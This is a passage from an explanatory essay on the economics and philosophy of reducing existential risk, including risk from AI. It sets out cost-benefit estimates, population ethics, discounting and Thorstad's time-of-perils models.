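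The value-of-life calculation still holds despite this problem, but setting a budget also requires an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. The formula gives a reduction of only about 0.03 points for that money. It probably underestimates the effect of small budgets, because it treats the first billion dollars as hardly more effective than the hundredth, whereas a real programme can start with the cheapest and most useful measures.

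Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger figures by comparing extinction with a far richer future. In one version of their model, safe AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year indefinitely, and a planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, that sacrifice puts people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The figure depends on how rich the imagined future is, so it can't be used as a budget for today. Because the planner counts consumption in every future year, the model, unlike Jones's, doesn't separate people now alive from their descendants.

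The 87.5% also depends on assuming that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, extra wealth compensates much less for a risk of death. With one such ceiling, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.28% in exchange for 30% growth. In slides by Jones (2025) on a similar choice, the tolerable risk is 33% without a ceiling and 2% or less with one, although even cautious people might accept 25% if AI also halved death rates.

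### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to actual policies. They argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk of catastrophes that kill at least five billion people by combining Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI portion of this estimate is probably too high, because Ord's 10% includes disempowerment without mass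 deaths.

The case for spending depends less on that total than on how much of it a programme removes. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value to Americans follows in five steps:

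1. If a catastrophe kills five billion people out of nine billion, each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range when they wrote, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
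5. About 79% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $510 billion.

The benefit to living Americans is therefore greater than the cost, even assuming a low value of life and a high discount rate. The assumed reduction in risk is again the weak input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. If the package reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, its cost would exceed its benefit to living Americans. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure and a less cautious value of life and discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

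Jones's formula, which covers AI alone, gives a reduction of less than 0.005 points for the same $400 billion. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from different guesses about how much the spending would reduce the risk, not from ethics or the value of life.

Counting people in other countries strengthens the case. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be a bargain for a group of countries that shared the cost.

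### Why not ask governments for more?

Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, could justify far larger sacrifices. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, people alive today should accept almost any hardship to make that slightly less likely. A government that acted on this view could pay scientists to leave risky fields, and could build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, funding both by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would not keep such a government in power, and that there are clear moral objections to pursuing policies a democracy would reject.

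They also expect a more modest policy to achieve most of the same safety, because many precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning system might halve the chance that it gets out of control. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

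A longtermist can reply that a quarter of a point is still worth an enormous amount if trillions of lives depend on it. Shulman and Thornley's example shows that later measures do less, but not that they do too little. But this is no reason to think voters would pay for those measures, so Shulman and Thornley's advice about what to ask of governments still stands.

### How many people might there be?

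Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that, without a catastrophe, humanity would last as long as its relative *Homo erectus* did, with a steady population of 10 billion:

**10,000,000,000 people × 1,600,000 years = 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> life-years**

If each person lives 80 years, that is 200 trillion lives, about 24,000 times the number of people now alive. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is larger because he assumed a future of a billion years, though with a tenth of the population.

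Much larger figures depend on people leaving the Earth, or on conscious computer programs whose lives matter as much as ours. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. Newberry multiplied the length of each possible future by the number of lives per century.

| Future | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
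|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Across the Solar System | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Across the Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Across the Milky Way, with digital people | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

The table lists possibilities, not forecasts, but the largest futures account for most of the expected lives even if they are very unlikely. Someone who gives humanity only a 0.1% chance of filling the Solar System gets an expected 10<sup>24</sup> lives from that possibility alone. Greaves and MacAskill also use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate, and they consider it a minimum. A 50% chance of no future people would only halve this estimate.

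They know that many readers will distrust a number that depends on space travel, so they also use a restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gets the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years, with 10 billion lives in each century.

The Earth-bound figures could be too high. Birth rates tend to fall as countries get richer, and the population may shrink after this century instead of staying at 10 billion. Continuing risk also shortens the expected future. But if humanity lasted just another 10,000 years with a billion people alive at a time, about 125 billion more people would live, roughly 15 times the present population.

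### Does the loss include people who will never exist?

Whether any of these numbers belong in the calculation depends on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, whenever they live. On this view, if future lives would be good on the whole, the loss from extinction includes the well-being of everyone who would have lived.

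On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but it wouldn't make anyone worse off by preventing their birth. The view can still count some people who aren't born yet, because a catastrophe in 2080 would kill many people born between now and then.

Take the cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk that Gowers assumed. Its value varies enormously with whose lives count:

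| Lives that count | Lives lost to extinction | Expected lives saved by the cut |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8.3 million |
| All future people, restricted estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 billion |
| All future people, main estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |

Many people intuitively think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child don't seem to have made the world worse, however happy the child would have been. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, says it is controversial whether adding lives worth living is good in itself.

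The intuition is hard to turn into a consistent rule. Suppose the couple could have no child, a child with a fairly happy life, or the same child with a very happy life. If "neutral" means that adding the child leaves the world exactly as good as before, both outcomes with a child are as good as having none, so they must be as good as each other. But the very happy life is plainly better. Defenders can avoid this contradiction by saying that having a child and not having one can't be ranked against each other. In that case, setting aside the deaths extinction would involve, survival and extinction may also be impossible to rank, and the formula for the benefit of preventing extinction has no number to use for future people. The rule also needs an exception for misery, since hardly anyone thinks it neutral to create a person who will only suffer.

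Total utilitarianism has its own awkward result. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Since each view has a serious problem, it would be rash to base a safety policy entirely on one of them.

One position in between would give each future person a thousandth of the weight of a living one. The restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives would then count as 100 billion, still 12 times the number of people alive today.

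The dispute over people not yet born matters less for catastrophes that leave many people alive. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI to make a regime permanent. A large population would exist with or without the dictator, so on most views it matters how well those people live. The strictest person-affecting views are an exception. Different people would be born under a dictatorship than in a free society, so no one born under the dictatorship would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill find such views implausible for this reason.

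### What discounting does to the future

Another way to shrink the loss is to discount it, giving each year less weight than the one before. At an annual rate *r*, something that happens in *t* years gets a weight of

**1 / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>**

| Annual rate | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | About 1 in 21,000 |
| 5% | 0.76% | About 1 in 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

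At a discount rate of 1% a year, 8.3 billion deaths a thousand years from now count as much as about 400,000 deaths today, and at 5% they count as far less than one.

Discounting also makes the length of the future almost irrelevant. With 10 billion people alive at a time, the discounted total in life-years is about 10 billion divided by the discount rate, however many millions of years follow. That gives 10<sup>12</sup> at 1% and 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> at 5%, compared with 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> without discounting.

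Millett and Snyder-Beattie show how much this can affect a policy. They consider spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards, which they assume would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological weapons. The cost per year of life saved depends on which of their estimates of the risk one uses:

| Estimate of extinction risk | No discounting | 1% a year | 5% a year |
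|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power laws | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries usually consider any price under $100,000 reasonable for a year of healthy life. If future people count in full, the plan is cheap on every estimate. With discounting, it meets that standard only if the survey is roughly right about the risk. The figures leave out the smaller epidemics that better health systems would prevent, so they don't show that the plan is bad.

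Whether a discount rate is justified depends on the reason for it. Governments discount future money because they could invest money in the meantime, and because an extra dollar does less good if people are richer by then. These are good reasons for Shulman and Thornley to discount over ten years, but they don't show that a death in the year 3026 matters less than a death now.

Uncertainty about humanity's survival is another good reason to discount future benefits. A benefit in a thousand years is worth something only if somebody is there to enjoy it. If other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting that long, and the benefit should get 37% of its weight. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant background risk has the same effect in their model as an equal increase in the discount rate. The size of this discount should be based on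 evidence about the risk, and it should not be applied again in a calculation that already multiplies by the chance of survival.

Pure time preference is different because it gives well-being less weight merely for coming later. At a rate of 5% a year, it implies that someone living in 1026 should have let everyone alive today die to avoid a moment's headache. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost all reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument for longtermism.

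A person might more plausibly care especially about their contemporaries, as parents do about their children. That could justify giving future people less weight, but not reducing that weight by the same percentage every year forever.

### Which policies need future people to count

Whether a precaution is worth buying depends on its cost per life saved and on what else the money could do. In a deliberately cautious estimate for AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. There is no hard evidence for the size of that reduction. If it is right and the catastrophe is extinction, the spending saves an expected 83,000 of the people now alive, at about $12,000 each. Around 3,400 of them would be Americans, so even if the US government ignored everyone else, it would pay less than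 $300,000 per American life. That is a small fraction of the $10 million per life that it routinely uses to judge whether safety rules are worth their cost.

A charity donor faces a harder comparison, because insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000. Counting only people now alive, the donor should buy bednets if the AI risk is 0.1%, but fund AI safety if the risk is 1%, because AI safety would then save a life for about $1,200. If 10<sup>14</sup> future lives count in full, AI safety costs about $1 a life and is by far the better choice at either level of risk. A donor's choice may therefore depend on people not yet born, even if a rich government's does not.

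Every view discussed here gives rich countries good reason to fund precautions that are cheap relative to the risk they remove. These probably include AI safety research, screening of DNA orders, early detection of new pathogens, safer laboratories and stockpiles of good masks.

Other policies make sense only if future lives count for a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that finding the last undiscovered asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide would cost up to $1.2 billion. The chance that one hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. Even if detection were certain to save everyone, the search would save about 55 living people in expectation, at $22 million each. The same search would save an expected 300,000 lives for every $100 on their main estimate of the future population, even with much more cautious assumptions about what detection could achieve.

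The same split would appear for a very expensive programme against AI or engineered pathogens. If $1 trillion lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, it would cost $120 million per life saved if only people alive now counted, but $10,000 per life if 10<sup>14</sup> future people counted too. Someone who cares only about people alive now would also see little value in preventing a catastrophe that would come after all of them had died.

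Refuges are a difficult case for governments because they would save few of the people now alive but might allow the survivors to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them if citizens are willing to pay, since a cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to benefit future generations as well as to protect themselves.

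## Why would the value of the whole future depend on choices made now?

If governments prevented an engineered pandemic in 2080 that would have killed everyone, but another pandemic killed everyone in 2180, they would have gained humanity one century. That century would be worth a great deal, but it would contain far fewer lives than the trillions in the larger estimates. Counting those trillions as saved means assuming that people who survive this century's dangers are likely to survive later ones too.

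### If the danger never falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the simplest model of this problem to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*. All existential catastrophes are extinctions, and nothing of value follows them. Since the chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>i</sup>, the expected value of the future is

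**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r) / r**

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Survivors gain this century's value, *v*, and then face a future just like the one people faced at the start, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the action is worth

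**fr × v/r = fv**

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to gain, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of it is worth only one century, because the survivors face the same danger in the next.

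A higher estimate of the risk weakens the case for action even more if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of *d* is then worth *d* × *v*/*r*, so removing one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%. The original probability does not appear in the formula for the benefit of an action, *d* × (*A* − *C*), but it matters here because the same risk returns every century, which lowers *A*, the value of the future if humanity avoids this catastrophe.

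Suppose each century contains 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points then saves an expected 50 million lives. That is six times as many as Gowers counted, but a tiny fraction of the 100 billion that follows from Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future population. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be justified by their benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the claim that such precautions have astronomical value.

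A longer-lasting measure helps less than one might expect. If an action cut the risk in every century by the same fraction *f*, its value would be *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century before the cut. If that risk is 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. A permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries, but nobody knows how to achieve one.

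### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might contain more people, or people with longer and better lives. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. Under quadratic growth the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, and the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*<sup>2</sup>. Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might occur if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in present centuries:

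| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

If the value of each century grows over time, preventing extinction now is worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk in later centuries is low. The most valuable centuries are far in the future, and humanity is unlikely to reach them if it faces a one in five chance of extinction in each century before then.

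Thorstad doubts that value will grow cubically for long. Current projections suggest the population will shrink, and a civilisation would have to be unusually determined to keep expanding in all directions for thousands of years. He thinks endless exponential growth is even less plausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries.

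These smooth curves leave out a sudden jump. In Newberry's scenarios, the Solar System could support a billion times as many lives per century as the Earth. If humanity reached that level in the third century from now and stayed there, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 64 million times as much as the present century, even if the risk in every later century were 20%. If the jump came only after a hundred centuries, it would add almost nothing to that value. Someone who expects the risk to stay high permanently can therefore still think prevention has astronomical value, but only if they also expect a huge expansion fairly soon.

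### A short dangerous period

The more common defence of astronomical value is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a short dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. He imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves, and only some learning to control it in time.

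Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, with a risk of *r* in each. After that the risk drops to *r*<sub>l</sub>, and a safe future is worth

**V<sub>safe</sub> = v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>) / r<sub>l</sub>**

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)<sup>N−1</sup>, before it reaches safety. The action is therefore worth

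**fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × V<sub>safe</sub> + fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>]**

The last term is the extra value gained during the dangerous period. It is always less than one century's worth of value, so any astronomical value has to come from the first term.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and will be 0.1% per century afterwards, so that a safe future is worth 999 centuries. If the danger lasts one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth

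**0.1 × 0.2 × 999v ≈ 20v**

If the danger lasts two centuries, humanity also has to survive the second, and the value falls to

**0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v ≈ 16v**

The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for this second case, but his table and formula both give 16. The figure of 160 is for a later risk of 0.01%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
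| 1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first will be safe after the weekend, so they should do almost anything to survive until then. The second will be safe only after a year and has practically no chance of surviving that long whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the days they have.

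If the dangerous period is short, a high estimate of the present risk can again strengthen the case for action. The factor *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>N−1</sup> is largest when *r*, the risk per century, equals 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries the danger will last. If the danger will last two centuries, cutting the risk by a tenth becomes more valuable as the risk rises, up to 50% per century. If it will last ten centuries, the value starts to fall once the risk passes 10%.

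The danger might also return. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán adds a second dangerous period after several centuries of calm. He says this reduces the value by about 25%, though his table shows a loss closer to a fifth. Under his assumptions, one more dangerous period weakens the argument only a little. A long series of them would bring back the simple model.

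### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

This argument works only if the risk falls a long way. A drop from 20% to 0.1% per century is a 200-fold reduction, and halving the risk would still leave humanity with a short expected future. Thorstad's 2022 paper called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later version examines three reasons to expect such a fall and concludes only that the hypothesis is not well supported.

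Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this growth should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care equally about everyone on Earth, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so its reason to prevent extinction could grow at most 20-fold. For China or India, each with more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. More patient governments would help too, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

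Thorstad's calculation of how much unity would reduce risk is too simple, because cooperation can do more than make each country care about more people. For example, a treaty can stop a race that no country could safely quit on its own. But he is right that a general hope that humanity will become wiser doesn't establish a 200-fold fall in risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more precise argument in 2020. In his economic model, a society divides its workers between making things to consume and producing safety. Consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it:

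**risk = constant × consumption<sup>ε</sup> × safety<sup>−β</sup>**

If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose if they die, so it makes sense to move more workers into safety. Under the right conditions, the risk rises at first and later falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution.

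Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he disputes its account of where the danger comes from. The risks from AI and biology grow with technology rather than with consumption. Buying more furniture, for example, doesn't make a pandemic more likely. Safety technology can be dangerous too, as a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. In practice each country would rather let others pay, since it benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not it contributes.

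Aschenbrenner's later work with Philip Trammell uses the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. When all risks are state risks, faster progress can make humanity safer by shortening the time it spends at each dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that speeding up technology across the board usually raises the total risk only if policy fails very badly or the acceleration itself adds danger.

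Doing risky experiments faster can increase their total risk. According to a paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged unless the annual risk rises more than in proportion to the pace. Suppose a laboratory that runs one experiment a year faces a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, while one that runs two a year faces 0.4%. Ten experiments then carry a total risk of about 1% at the slower pace and 2% at the faster one.

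Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against the view that stopping technological growth is safe. It is a much weaker argument for speeding up AI, because competing companies may cut corners on safety. The finding also doesn't show how low the risk will eventually fall.

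Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of Ord's total for existential risk. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop an AI able to take over the Earth, and he thinks someone able to infect everyone on Earth could probably send the pathogen to Mars too. Colonies could help against an accidental outbreak, because the colonists would have warning and already live behind airlocks. Distance would protect colonies around other stars much better, but settling them would take many thousands of years, and the argument works only if the dangerous period is far shorter than that.

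### Could safe AI end the danger?

All these replies leave out the argument that many people find most persuasive, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because the questions it raises are too difficult for a single paper.

The argument starts from the difference between state risks, which persist, and transition risks, which end once the transition is over. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, points out that superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but that the danger might not persist if humanity survives. A 10% transition risk leaves a 90% chance of survival however long the future lasts. If the same 10% risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 35%.

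Safe AI might also reduce other risks. It could help design sensors that detect a new pathogen within days, and cheap filters or sterilising equipment that stop it spreading. It could also detect and block dangerous AI systems. AI inspectors might make arms treaties easier to enforce, because each side could check what the other was doing without learning its secrets. Some people imagine a "singleton", a single authority with a permanent advantage over all rivals, which could keep such protections in place for millions of years. The critique describes a benign singleton as less likely than not, but far from impossible.

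Each part of this argument is open to doubt. Future technologies will probably be more powerful than today's, so the reasons for worrying about this century may apply even more strongly to the next. Scientists did not publicly warn of mirror life until 2024, and there is no reason to think it will be the last surprise. Safe AI could help people foresee new dangers, but it could also speed up the research that creates them.

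Defence may also be harder than attack. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that a powerful AI system can do damage almost at random, whereas people trying to limit the damage have to coordinate precise responses. Defences that work on average can still lapse for a moment, and the same lapse does more harm as AI systems get stronger. The paper concludes that safety work can make things worse by postponing a failure until AI is powerful enough to do greater damage. This conclusion is much less convincing for extinction. If a failure would already kill everyone, postponing it can't make it deadlier and gives people extra years of life. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that some failure will eventually happen, which safety work is meant to prevent.

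A singleton would avoid the problem of rival attackers, but it would give one authority enough power to control the whole future. If its values were bad, nobody could replace it. The more reliably a system prevents every challenge to itself, the more important it is to get that system right at the start.

Some versions of the time-of-perils argument assume that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind this claim. AI has since advanced much faster than the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected, so it would be unwise to rely on slow progress, but fast progress doesn't show that AI will make humanity safe. The argument also doesn't need a sudden leap in intelligence, since AI could make humanity safe by gradually making defences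 much better.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* estimates a 5% or 10% chance that AI, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. A reader who asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50% was told that it was a subjective judgement.

Even a modest chance that the danger is temporary greatly raises the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01% per century, and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about eight centuries. If the later risk in the hopeful case is one in a million per century, the same cut is worth about 800 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the hopeful case, which the person making the calculation considers unlikely, and its size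 depends on how safe they assume that future to be.

Uncertainty about the present level of risk doesn't have the same effect. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the permanent risk is 20% or 0.02%, so averaging over the two gives the same value. The expected value of cutting the risk depends instead on the chance that the risk is substantial now and will be very low later.

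### Removing one risk among several

The danger from AI is not the only one humanity faces this century. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and everything else has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the probability of survival is

**0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%**

Removing the AI risk completely raises the chance of survival from 85.5% to 95%. The gain is 9.5 percentage points instead of 10 because, in some of the cases where AI would have killed everyone, something else would have done so anyway. If the other risks came to 50%, removing the AI risk would raise the chance of survival only from 45% to 50%.

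The loss is small within one century unless the other risks are very high, but repeated over many centuries it becomes the problem that the simple model describes. Precautions against different dangers also make each other more valuable. In the example, removing the other risks gains 4.5 points if the AI risk remains, but five points if the AI risk is already gone, because more people survive to benefit.

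AI complicates this sum because it could change the other risks. McAleese (2022) observes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence could reduce, including engineered biology. A delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is the larger danger and raise it if the others are larger.

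For example, suppose a safe superintelligence would end all other risks, and a ten-year delay would lower the risk from AI from 10% to 8%. Without the delay, the chance of survival is 90%. If other risks come to 1% over the decade, the delay raises the chance of survival to 0.92 × 0.99, or about 91%. If they come to 3%, the delay lowers it to about 89%. The break-even point is just over 2% for the decade. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to well under that, so on his figures this delay would be worthwhile, though one that reduced AI risk by less might not be.

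### How long does an effect last?

Because a century is a long time for a policy to last, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years instead of centuries and lets an action's effect last for any number of years. He suggests that a law limiting the computing power used for AI might survive only until the next election, while a space-based asteroid shield could work for thousands of years.

In one of his examples, the annual risk is about 0.22% for a century, or roughly 20% in total, and then 0.01% until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of surviving those years by about 0.56 percentage points. The future this protects is worth about 5,100 years of a world like the present one, so the action is worth 28.6 such years.

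The longer an action reduces risk, the more it is worth, but with diminishing returns. Muñoz Morán also considers a constant risk and an action that removes a ten-thousandth of it. Extending the effect from one year to 50 makes the action about 47 times as valuable, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by less than half. Later years count for less because humanity may not reach them. He suspects that few real actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and other people might have taken the same step a little later. If a government adopts a safety rule that lasts ten years, but would otherwise have adopted it in year five, only the first four or five years of its effect are due to the earlier decision.

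The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds these ways of losing an effect into a more general model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He starts with an action that makes a good state of the world, such as the survival of civilisation, slightly more likely. Later events can cancel the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the action saved, or the good state might have come about anyway. If such events occur at an annual rate *q*, the share of the original effect that remains after *t* years is

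**e<sup>−qt</sup>**

At a rate of 0.1% a year, 37% of the effect remains after a thousand years and about 0.005% after ten thousand. If every year has the same value, the action's total effect over all future years is 1/*q* times its effect in the first year. That is a thousand times at a rate of 0.1% and ten thousand times at 0.01%.

Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction, so that its value grows with the cube of the time since it set out. The total is then proportional to 1/*q*<sup>4</sup>, so making the cancelling events ten times rarer makes the action 10,000 times as valuable. A late start reduces the total: if the rate is 0.1% a year, waiting a thousand years to begin settlement loses 63% of the value.

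Nobody knows the right rate, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities instead of choosing a single figure. This can greatly raise the expected value. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. With cubic growth, the average value is about a hundred times what it would be if the rate were certain to be 0.1%, and 99% of it comes from the unlikely low rate. Tarsney's model can therefore support longtermism without assuming that the future is probably safe, but on some views about the world that support depends on very small probabilities of enormous gains.

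A simpler calculation shows why averaging the annual rates would be a mistake. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which implies a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this risk at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of survival would be 37%. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible should put humanity's chance of surviving that long at about 18%, the average of the two chances. Averaging the annual risks instead, to get 0.055%, would give a chance of only 0.4%.

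### Is this the hinge of history?

Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that people now live at the hinge of history. He thought that if humanity acts wisely over the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. This claim goes further than the claim that we live in a time of perils, because a century could be very dangerous without being influential if nobody alive then could do anything about the danger.

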